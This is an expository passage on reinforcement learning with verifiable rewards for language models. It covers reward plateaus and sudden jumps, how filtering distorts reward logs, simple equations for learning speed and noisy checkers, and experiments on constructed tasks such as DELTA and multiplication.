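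Even a real flip doesn't have to reflect a sudden change. If the success rate rises gradually from 2 to 4 percent, the chance of at least one success in 8 rollouts rises from 15 to 28 percent, so some problems will switch from "unsolved" to "solved". The label makes a gradual change look all-or-nothing, as exact-match metrics do in the debate about pretraining. A problem would give better evidence of a jump if it had no successes in several hundred samples at one checkpoint and a high success rate a few steps later. Researchers have looked for such cases in constructed tasks, including the DELTA tasks discussed later.

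### Learning from failed groups

If flat stretches come from a lack of signal, they should shorten when failed groups receive one. Zhu and colleagues tested this with NAPO, which leaves GRPO unchanged when a group contains a success. When all rollouts fail, NAPO gives them advantages between 0 and −1, with the largest penalties for failures in which the model was most uncertain at the start. They reason that an update can redirect the model more easily where several next tokens are plausible.

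| Test set | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: NAPO | Pass@256: base | Pass@256: GRPO | Pass@256: NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Math-Beyond | 13.4 | 13.5 | 39.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |

NAPO's gains over GRPO are mostly at large k. The 10-point gain in pass@256 on AIME 2024 is 3 of the 30 problems, and the gain on AIME 2025 is 2 problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO's pass@256 was higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 but fell from 20.0 to 13.3 percent on AIME 2025. Zhu and colleagues repeated some of the evaluations but not the training, so the differences may not hold with other random seeds.

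They also tried giving every failure the same advantage of −0.1. NAPO beat this control by 20 points in pass@1 on AIME 2024, so grading the penalties matters. But plain GRPO must also have beaten the control by a wide margin, which suggests that much of the gap arose because the uniform penalty hurt performance.

### Problems that seem unlearnable

Sometimes a model solves a problem during training and still hardly improves on it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) defines a problem as hard if the model initially solves it less than 10 percent of the time. A hard problem is unlearnable if training produced at least one correct rollout but the final model still succeeds in less than 10 percent of 32 attempts. In three runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30.2 percent of the hard problems were unlearnable every time and 25.6 percent were learnable every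 time.

Chen, He and Zhao tested several explanations for this. They made sure each group contained one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, replaying earlier successes if necessary. They also loosened the clip, removed the KL penalty, trained on the unlearnable problems alone in groups of 64, and fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from a larger model. The unlearnable problems still lagged.

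They then compared gradients, the directions in which correct rollouts would move the weights. Gradients from unlearnable problems were less similar to those from other problems, so learning other problems would help less with these. They conclude that the model represents unlearnable problems poorly and that reinforcement learning can hardly fix this.

The correct rollouts were also often poor examples to learn from. In one, the model had to find a volume in a region where no coordinate is negative. It described the region as a square with corners at negative coordinates, yet got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding such a response doesn't teach a method that works on other problems. When training continued longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on validation problems fell. The model may have been memorizing answers, in which case a real jump in reward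 on one problem would not mean that its reasoning had improved.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) found that the model does learn the problems labeled unlearnable, but slowly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 MATH problems, which they grouped as in the original study. The average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 steps on the unlearnable problems (95 percent interval 0.026 to 0.059), 0.112 on the learnable ones and 0.380 on the easy ones.

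Some of the disagreement could come from how the original study chose its groups. It selected unlearnable problems by their low success at the end of training, so their curves had to end low in those runs, but not necessarily in new ones. The reply also used smaller batches than the original study and limited responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120.

Chakma and colleagues also found that the "unlearnable" label depends heavily on how researchers assign it. Of 292 hard problems, the original rule labeled 74 unlearnable when applied to all five runs together, and between 145 and 150 when applied to one run at a time. The five-run version excluded 218 problems because at least one run never produced a correct rollout for them, but the model solved 116 of these at least once when given 128 attempts.

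Much of the instability comes from sampling. When the researchers tested one unchanged model twice with 32 samples per problem, 80 percent of the problems that were hard in either test were hard in both. The overlap between different training runs was 75 percent, so resampling alone produced about four fifths as much disagreement as changing the training run. The researchers estimate that 80 percent overlap requires about 40 samples per problem and 90 percent requires about 242. With 8 samples, the usual group size, the expected overlap is 63 percent.

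Gradients from easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to each other as gradients from unlearnable problems. But easy problems yield more correct rollouts to average over, which makes their gradients look more alike. When the comparison used 11 correct rollouts per problem in both groups, the ratio fell to 1.5, although only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts for this test.

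Missing signal explains at most part of the slow learning. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, about two thirds of the 3.1 for learnable ones, but their reward rose only about 38 percent as fast. The cause of the remaining difference is unknown.

### How filtering changes a reward log

Many recipes discard zero-advantage groups, which can be a large share of the data. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on MATH with 8 rollouts per group, 53.6 percent of early steps and 61.8 percent of late steps produced such groups. If the software logs the average reward only for the groups it keeps, the reward curve can move in the opposite direction from the model's ability.

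Suppose half the training problems are hard and half are moderate, and each group has 16 rollouts. All figures below are percentages.

| Stage | Success on hard problems | Success on moderate problems | Average over all groups | Average over retained groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

The model improves at every stage, but the filtered average starts and ends at 50 percent. The average falls when the model first succeeds on the hard problems, because they enter the average with low scores. It falls again when the model masters the moderate problems and they drop out. The later rise from 12 to 50 percent overstates the model's improvement, which is 20 points.

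Filtering can also make progress on a hard problem look flat. In groups of 8, a retained group has at least one success, so its average reward can't be below 12.5 percent. If the true success rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, the average over retained groups rises only from 13 to 15 percent. Chen, He and Zhao trained with this filter, and at least one of their reward plots leaves out problems without a correct rollout. Some of the flatness they observed may therefore come from this omission. Chakma and colleagues rely on slopes instead of final rewards because of this problem, but filtering can distort slopes too. Li, Chen and Lu avoided the distortion by sampling a fixed set of problems at every checkpoint and keeping all the results.

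Step counts can be misleading here too, as they were in comparisons between the open replications. A filtered run looks faster by step than by rollout because the filter needs extra rollouts to fill its batches with useful groups. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, it needed 2.9 million rollouts, compared with 737,000 for ordinary sampling. In *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), it needed about twice as many as ordinary sampling.

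The choice of training problems affects what the model learns as well as what the training log shows. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) argues that this choice changes the training objective, even if the advantage formula stays the same. In Li, Chen and Lu's experiments, training that stayed on medium-difficulty problems reached 64.5 percent on GSM8K, averaged over three seeds. Moving on to somewhat harder problems raised this to 65.9 percent, but going further lowered it to 64.1 percent. The effect can also be small. Chakma and colleagues compared two rules that removed 5.0 and 27.6 percent of the usable training signal, and the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy.

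## Mathematical models of plateaus and jumps

When a model rarely solves a problem, each success makes the next one more likely. A one-variable equation can show how this feedback produces a long plateau and then a fast rise.

### One problem and two possible answers

Suppose the model answers a single problem either correctly or wrongly, and one adjustable number z sets its success rate p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

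This is the two-answer case of softmax, the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities. Policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, moves z in the direction that increases the expected reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). If t measures training time (the number of updates multiplied by their size), then

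dz/dt = p(1 − p).

A change in z also changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so the two factors multiply:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, doubling it makes learning four times as fast. The model samples twice as many correct answers to learn from, and because of the softmax, the same shift in z changes p by twice as much.

GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)), which gives

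dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2).

In supervised learning, every example shows the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to find it first. This removes one factor of p, leaving dp/dt = p(1 − p)². The table gives the time required under each equation. The units differ between columns, so times can only be compared within a column.

| Success rate | Policy gradient | Divided by the standard deviation | Supervised learning |
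|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 11 | 13 |

Under plain policy gradient, the model takes about 1,000 units to reach 10 percent and only 27 more to reach 90 percent. With the division, it takes 58 units to reach 10 percent and 11 more to reach 90 percent. Both curves are smooth, but on a chart of the whole run each looks like a plateau followed by a jump.

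A more continuous metric would not remove this jump, because the parameter z itself speeds up. Under plain policy gradient, z takes 37 times as long to increase by 4.7, as the success rate rises from 0.001 to 0.1, as it does to increase by another 4.4, as the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. However, the jump only amplifies an answer the model already gave.

The length of the plateau depends on p, the model's initial success rate on a problem. Without dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, the length is roughly proportional to 1/p, so a problem that the model initially solves a tenth as often takes ten times as long to start improving quickly. With the division, it takes only about three times as long. The division helps less in practice, because a success at p = 0.001 has an advantage of about 32 in theory, but at most 3.9 in a group of 16 samples.

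### Errors in the checker

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this equation to checkers that make mistakes. In their paper, p is the probability of a bad answer, so p falls as the model learns. With p as the success rate, as above, their equation for the simplest case is

dp/dt = J p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. J is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. The success rate rises when J is positive and falls when J is negative. At J = 0, it has no tendency to move either way.

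As long as J is positive, the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, which the paper summarizes as "rate, not fate". The paper estimates that J = 0.5 requires about twice as much training. But in its equation, the delay also depends on the kind of error, and at the same J, accepting wrong answers can prolong a plateau much more than rejecting correct ones. With a perfect checker, the model needs about 58 time units to raise its accuracy from 0.001 to 0.1. At J = 0.3, the model needs about 106 if the checker rejects 70 percent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, but about 1,500 if it accepts 70 percent of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones.

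Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on programming problems for 1,410 steps and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The base model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems. They averaged the results over five runs.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
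| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning turns into degradation close to J = 0, as predicted. The two runs with J = 0.3 also fit the calculation above, since false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The paper explains this difference with its formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster learning when the checker never rejects correct answers, the opposite of what happened.

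The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation predicts. According to the equation, the decline should be less than a third as fast as the gains at J = 0.3 and should slow as successes become rare. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown past the length limit, where they earn nothing even if the reasoning is correct, which would lower J further.

In other experiments, J alone did not determine the outcome. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results in a group of rollouts. Average scores stayed within 1 point of the clean runs when the chance of reversal was 20 percent or less, and fell substantially when it was 40 percent or more. Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at a 20 percent chance the average update still has 60 percent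 of its normal strength. A 10 percent chance of reversal gives the same J whether it applies to individual rollouts or whole groups, but the best score was 86.4 with individual reversals and 89.1 with group reversals. The lower score may be because one false success among seven failures gets a large advantage, though only two runs used individual reversals.

The outcome also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* describes runs in which Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when 40 percent of the questions had flipped rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, even though J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from coin-toss rewards are another exception, because J is zero for such rewards. The equation assumes random errors, so it doesn't cover a checker that the model can learn to fool.

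A KL penalty softens the threshold in Rad and colleagues' model, so that the success rate settles above the reference model's if J is positive and below it if J is negative. Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO with a KL penalty and a perfect checker has a stable success rate above the reference model's, provided the reference model sometimes succeeds. This analysis assumes that each round of training fully optimizes the objective, so it describes where training can end up but not how long a plateau lasts.

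### States that training cannot leave

The equation gives no change at p = 0 or p = 1. Rad and colleagues infer that RLVR can strengthen ways of reasoning that the base model already has but can't create ones to which it gives zero probability. They connect this with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with RLVR-trained models when given enough samples.

But a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the barrier is a plateau that lengthens without limit as the starting success rate approaches zero. At a starting rate of one in a million, the model needs about a million time units to reach 10 percent, or about 2,000 with the division by the standard deviation. The plateau may last longer than any practical run. The equation also treats each problem in isolation, so the absorbing state at zero limits what a model can learn from one problem alone. In a real model,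 training on other problems can raise the success rate on this one.

When a problem has several correct solution methods, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that the one that is most common at the start will come to dominate. If two methods account for 60 and 40 percent of the correct answers, the first method's share grows and the second's shrinks, even though both earn the same reward. This prediction is consistent with the losses in pass@k at large k. It also means a sudden switch to a previously rare method needs another explanation, such as a higher success rate.

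### Competing answers and competing problems

Partial credit can make a plateau much longer. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0, as in the oat-zero run on Countdown. If the model gives correct answers 0.1% of the time, well-formatted wrong answers 80% of the time, and other outputs 19.9% of the time, the expected policy-gradient update makes the correct answer less likely. This happens because well-formatted wrong answers earn more than the average reward and are so common that they gain most of the probability the other outputs lose.

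Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this effect self-trapping and show that escape can be exponentially slow. In a simulation from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized model stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million iterations. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the expected update on a single problem always favors the correct answer, so this trap requires partial credit.

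Problems can also compete with each other. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analyzed two problems that share a parameter but require opposite choices. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂, then

dp₁/dt = 2p₁²(1 − p₁)² − p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂),

and the same holds for p₂ with the roles exchanged. At success rates of 5 and 20 percent, the easier problem improves while the harder one gets worse. Once the model has mastered the easier problem, the harder one has to recover from an even lower rate. In simulations with eight such problems, runs passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus largely disappeared when each problem had its own network or when the researchers used supervised learning.

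### Learning long problems from short ones

In Huang and colleagues' theory, by contrast, learning to solve some problems helps the model solve others. Their task gives the model one of d possible states to start from and a list of L operations that each turn one state into another. The model applies the operations in order and writes down every intermediate state, but it earns a reward only if the final state is correct.

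The model is a one-layer transformer, a much simplified version of the network behind language models. Its attention layer selects the next operation from the list, and a second component, the MLP, applies it. The researchers freeze the MLP with weights that already perform any single operation almost perfectly, so training only has to teach the attention layer which operation comes next.

At first, attention gives every operation on the list equal weight, so the MLP receives a blend of all of them. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning still succeeds if the list is no longer than a constant C, which depends on the MLP. If the list is longer than 2C, the model initially does no better than guessing, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with L. Some guesses earn a reward, but they carry almost no information about which operation to select. Supervised learning avoids this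 plateau because it gives feedback on every step.

The theory describes progress with a single quantity, the margin m, which is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the reward is about m^L, and the update is proportional to m^L(1 − m).

| Margin m | Reward, 5 steps | Update, 5 steps | Reward, 45 steps | Update, 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
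| 0.5 | 3% | 0.016 | Near 0 | About 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.059 | 0.9% | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.0095 | 64% | 0.0064 |

Short problems therefore provide nearly all the learning signal at first. As the model masters them, their signal fades, and longer problems then provide most of it if the margin has become large enough. The real gap between short and long problems is wider than in the table, because with the same weights the model has a smaller margin on a long list than on a short one.

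Huang and colleagues then train on a mixture of problem lengths, each R times the one before. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that when R is large and the model has reached 99 percent reward on one length, its reward on the next stays below 1 percent for a time that grows like d^(C−1). The reward then rises from 1 to 99 percent in a time that grows at most in proportion to the problem's length. When there are many possible states, the plateau is far longer than the rise.

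If R is a moderate constant, the next length starts to provide a useful signal before the previous length's signal fades. The paper calls this a relay. A second theorem shows that the plateau's duration then grows no faster than d^(RC/(R+C)−1). For C = 10 and R = 2, the exponent falls from 9 to at most 0.67. The final rise on each length is fast in both cases, even if a relay keeps the average steady.

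The model keeps learning during a long plateau, even though the reward is flat. Small updates from problems it has almost mastered sharpen its attention until it can solve the longer problems.

Huang and colleagues ran a small simulation with 96 states, in which training on problems of a single length worked for 5 steps but not for 15 or 45. When they mixed all three lengths, progress spread from shorter to longer problems. With a mixture of 5-step and 35-step problems, reward on the longer problems stayed near zero through the end of training, so this run shows the predicted plateau but not the jump. It also departs from the theory because its operations give the same final state in any order. They expect this to have little effect at these lengths.

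### Multiplying long numbers

Huang and colleagues tested the same idea on two language models by training them to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers. They ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with 8 rollouts per problem and evaluated the models on each number length every 25 steps.

The first experiments trained each model to multiply numbers of a single length, to test what it could learn without help from easier problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when trained on 3-digit or 4-digit numbers, but stayed at zero throughout training on 5-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B-Base learned 4-, 5- and 6-digit multiplication, and it also generalized to some lengths it had not trained on, up to 9 digits.

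| Model | Mixture with small gaps | Mixture with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Every length from 3 to 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With small gaps, performance on each harder length rose sharply soon after it had improved on an easier one, and the model made some progress even on the hardest. With large gaps, performance plateaued for a long time on the middle length and stayed at zero on the hardest.

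For the smaller model, the mixture with large gaps contained more 6-digit and 9-digit problems because it divided the training data among three lengths instead of seven. Slow progress on those lengths is therefore unlikely to come from too little practice. The larger model's mixtures are harder to compare because the model may be unable to learn 18-digit multiplication however small the gaps are. The 10-digit problems appear in both mixtures and allow a fairer comparison.

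As in the parity example, the tested model always wrote its most likely token, which may make the jumps look sharper than they were. A model with zero accuracy in such a test may still have received a signal during training. Logs of the training rollouts would show when successes began.

### Assumptions and testable predictions

Huang and colleagues' proof assumes that the elementary skill is already perfect and that harder problems differ only in length. It leaves out planning and search, as well as the rare skills mentioned earlier. Multiplication fits the assumptions fairly well because longer numbers mostly require more of the same operations, but competition mathematics fits them much less well. A one-layer model with a frozen MLP also can't learn a new elementary skill during training, so the theory can't rule out that larger models do.

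The equations also use exact average gradients, as if each update drew on unlimited data, but real groups often contain no successes. The proof uses plain policy gradient, while the multiplication runs used GRPO with Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. Adam could shorten a plateau by enlarging small but consistent updates. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) constructs a case where the success rate keeps falling because the update steps are too large, even though the reward signal points in the right direction.

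Some predictions don't depend on these details and can be checked in ordinary training runs. Researchers could estimate the base model's success rate on each hard problem from thousands of samples, then record when that rate starts to rise sharply during training. If the single-problem equation holds, problems with lower initial success rates should have longer plateaus, and the rise from 10 to 50 percent should take as long as the rise from 50 to 90. If learning on other problems matters more, the initial success rate will be a poor predictor of when the rise begins.

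The relay theory predicts that adding problems of intermediate difficulty will shorten a plateau. It also predicts that removing problems the model has nearly mastered can prolong one, because the small updates from those problems prepare the model for harder ones. SRPO drops problems after the model solves them in every rollout, which could therefore prolong a plateau. A test would need to compare runs with and without this rule while keeping the number of hard problems the same, since dropping easy problems otherwise leaves more room for hard ones.

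Scoring the intermediate steps of long problems during a plateau would test the relay theory more directly. If it is right, partial products in multiplication, for example, should become steadily more accurate while the final answers are still wrong. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) instead proposes that training moves suddenly between regions of the weights that correspond to distinct solutions. That explanation would be more plausible if accuracy on the partial products stayed flat and then rose together with accuracy on the final answers. Such tests are easier on constructed tasks such as DELTA, where researchers control which skills a problem requires.

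## Experiments on constructed tasks

Outsiders don't know everything in the pretraining data of Qwen or Llama models, so they can't determine where a method came from by sampling a model more often. Some researchers therefore invent tasks with rules or symbols that no model can have seen. They can also set the difficulty of each problem, choose which skills it requires and, in some tasks, check every step of a solution. However, models may learn an invented puzzle differently from competition mathematics.

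### A puzzle the model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families by the skill they require. Several families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colored squares. A "puller" removes the front square and routes the robot according to that square's color, and a "painter" adds a square at the end. The researchers wrote a small programming language to replace the game's drawings, along with new puzzles, so Qwen's pretraining data can't have contained either. In the HAS family, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

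Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every HAS problem. The 12,800 failures on the 100 test problems are still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02 percent. Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 742 other HAS problems. They used a full-pass reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test case and 0 otherwise, and a per-test reward, which is the fraction of test cases passed.

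| Reward | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Full-pass from the start | No progress |
| Per-test throughout | Reward levels off after about 100 steps; under 0.01 percent of programs pass fully |
| Per-test, then full-pass | Under 1 percent pass fully for about 450 steps, then nearly 100 percent |

During those 450 flat steps, the model earned a reward only for a full pass, and the run had no KL penalty, so the jump must have come from rare successes. With 768 programs per step, a success rate of 0.01 percent gives about one success every 13 steps, and a rate of 1 percent gives seven or eight per step.

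The single-problem equation for GRPO produces a similar curve. Starting from 0.01 percent, the success rate takes about seven times as long to reach 1 percent as to climb from there to 90 percent. Sun and colleagues also found that the jump came earlier when they replayed up to three previous successes alongside new rollouts, as one would expect if successes were scarce. Amplification of rare successes is enough to explain the jump's abrupt shape.

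In a blog post, Sun and colleagues argue that Manufactoria requires tape tricks that models wouldn't learn from ordinary programming data. But two printed responses to the same HAS problem suggest that the model could produce the main idea before training. Its pre-training response proposed a finite-state machine, a program that remembers only how much of the sequence it has matched. The program it wrote could accept only tapes that began with the sequence, because it rejected the robot at the first wrong color instead of continuing to search. The program also left out the keywords that declare a puller.

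The trained model followed the same plan but returned to the correct state after each wrong color, which is the textbook method for finding a sequence in a text. One pair of responses can't show how often the untrained model planned this way. In this example, though, the trained model solved the puzzle by correctly carrying out a strategy the untrained model had already attempted.

### What the partial credit supplied

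In HAS, the full-pass reward failed on its own and the per-test reward supplied the missing signal, so the experiment doesn't show that a right-or-wrong reward can create an ability. But this partial credit fell far short of teaching the solution, since the model still failed more than 99 percent of the time when the full-pass stage began. A model can even score high on the per-test reward without making progress, because a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

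Partial credit also failed on PREPEND, a harder family in which the program must add squares to the front of the tape. The per-test reward rose modestly, then leveled off, and the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

Easier problems can replace partial credit if they require a related skill. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two similarly difficult intermediate families, and finally on HAS. When the intermediate task was to check whether a tape matched a pattern, the model learned to solve nearly all of HAS. When the task was to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with another number, the model's success rate on HAS stayed low.

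Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same with a different puzzle. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, and its success rate stayed at zero under four reinforcement learning methods. Two of the methods score individual steps, and one of those two uses a second model to judge whether a step helps. Even when the second model could often solve the task, the trained model's responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

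Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, with only the final answer rewarded. Other easy graphs didn't help. The model learned to check only two branches when the added graphs had two branches of five nodes, and to look up a single connection when they had five branches of two nodes.

A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten ones. The model can therefore learn most of the method on easier problems before it earns any reward on the hard ones, much like the relay in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

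In some experiments, most of the improvement comes from the warm-up. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to apply four string operations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 percent. A warm-up of supervised training on composed examples raised it to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then added only 10 points. In DELTA, by contrast, nearly all of the gain in full passes came after the warm-up.

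### Repeats and transfer

Sun and colleagues saw the same plateau and jump when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different model family, on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also jumped on the pattern-matching tasks, but its performance collapsed when training continued. The untrained model occasionally solved these tasks, so the researchers could compare training with and without a warm-up. The model improved slowly and sometimes slipped back with the full-pass reward alone, but improved faster and more steadily when 100 steps of per-test reward came first. The steepness of the curve therefore depends partly on the reward schedule.

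The published settings list only one random seed, and repeating the runs would require a lot of compute, since 1,000 steps take about three days on 16 H100 GPUs.

The third repeat used BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. This is a popular informal test of language models, so pretraining may well have included similar programs. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve some of the basic problems, and the researchers used the full-pass reward from the start. The full-pass rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70 percent. A plateau and jump can therefore occur without partial credit, at least when the model already succeeds occasionally.

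After training on basic problems from six families, the model scored as follows on new ones:

| Test problems | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|
| Basic, same families | 70 to 85 percent |
| Easy | 50 to 75 percent |
| Medium | 15 to 50 percent |
| Hard | Under 10 percent |
| Two trained features combined, such as a moving box and gravity | 60 to 70 percent |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

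The model scored near zero on the combinations before training, so its success on them after training is evidence that it recombined skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), DELTA's predecessor for mathematics, models usually failed to combine two skills they had learned separately. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code because a program can merge two simulation modules without a new line of reasoning. In both projects, training almost never led to solutions that required a different strategy.

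### Choosing between known methods

DELTA's puzzles are new, but it is still unknown which methods Qwen already has for solving them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods the model had by teaching them to it. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary labels and set two kinds of problem. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a given number, which suits working forward through the list. In an inversion problem, it finds the unknown number that the operations started from, which suits working backward.

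They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions with 2 to 5 operations that used one method or a random mixture of both, then applied GRPO to problems with 6 to 9 operations. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems.

| Methods taught | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 steps which to use for each kind of problem. The backward-only model improved from 38.9 to 96.0 percent on inversion but stayed near 12 percent on evaluation. No new method appeared in any run. Fast improvement can therefore come from choosing better among known methods, a form of amplification.

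Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems that chain several evaluation or inversion tasks together. GRPO taught the model to handle chains of three to five if fine-tuning had included chains of two. It brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included only single tasks, even though the model knew how to do each part. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflicting result, that reinforcement learning can teach models to compose old skills into new ones. The model in that paper may have learned to compose during pretraining, and researchers can rule this out only if they know all of its pretraining data.

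### A grammar with checkable steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. The language's grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters. Every string comes from only one letter, so the model can also contract a string back into its letter. The pretraining data consist of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

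After pretraining, the model received a long word and had to contract it to the one letter from which the researchers had expanded it. The reward was 1 if the steps followed the required format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It didn't depend on whether each step obeyed the grammar, but the researchers could check this afterward. They sorted the steps into four kinds:

- A primitive contraction applies one rule, such as replacing "ae" with "c".
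- A macro contraction merges successive rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.
- A parallel contraction applies separate rules to different parts of the word at once.
- A spurious contraction doesn't follow from the rules.

The model could write only 256 tokens. A solution made of primitive steps fits within this limit on level 1 problems, but each further level adds one step, so problems from level 2 upward need a shortcut. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on levels 1 to 5.

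With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 test problems, or 17.5 percent. It solved 10 of 16 at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model solved problems even at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The pretrained model's four solutions at levels 2 and 3 would not have fit within the limit using primitive steps alone, so it must occasionally have taken shortcuts, valid or not, although its training data contained none.

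GRPO first made the model better at primitive contractions. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model found new macros throughout training, most rapidly around iteration 10,000, but by the end it mostly reused earlier ones. The model's method did change, but over thousands of iterations, so "phase" describes the change better than "jump".

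The model combined rules it had already learned into steps that did not appear in its pretraining data, and the reward then made the useful steps common. The token limit also contributed to the change, because it prevented the model from solving the harder problems one rule at a time. A larger limit would have made these shortcuts less useful.

### Rejection fine-tuning as a comparison

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler way to amplify successes. It discards failed rollouts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran RFT and GRPO on the same problems, with four rollouts per problem, and averaged the results over three seeds. RFT improved faster at first but leveled off, while GRPO kept improving and overtook it. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems. RFT also produced macros, but it produced far more spurious contractions.

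To explain the difference, the researchers calculate how GRPO treats a particular kind of step. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and the step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n), and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). The advantages of all the rollouts that contain the step add up to

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

GRPO reinforces a step only if it is more common in successes than in failures. In a group with two successes and two failures, a spurious contraction that appears in one success and both failures gets a total advantage of −1 (+1 from the success and −1 from each failure). RFT discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successful rollouts, including the one with the spurious contraction.

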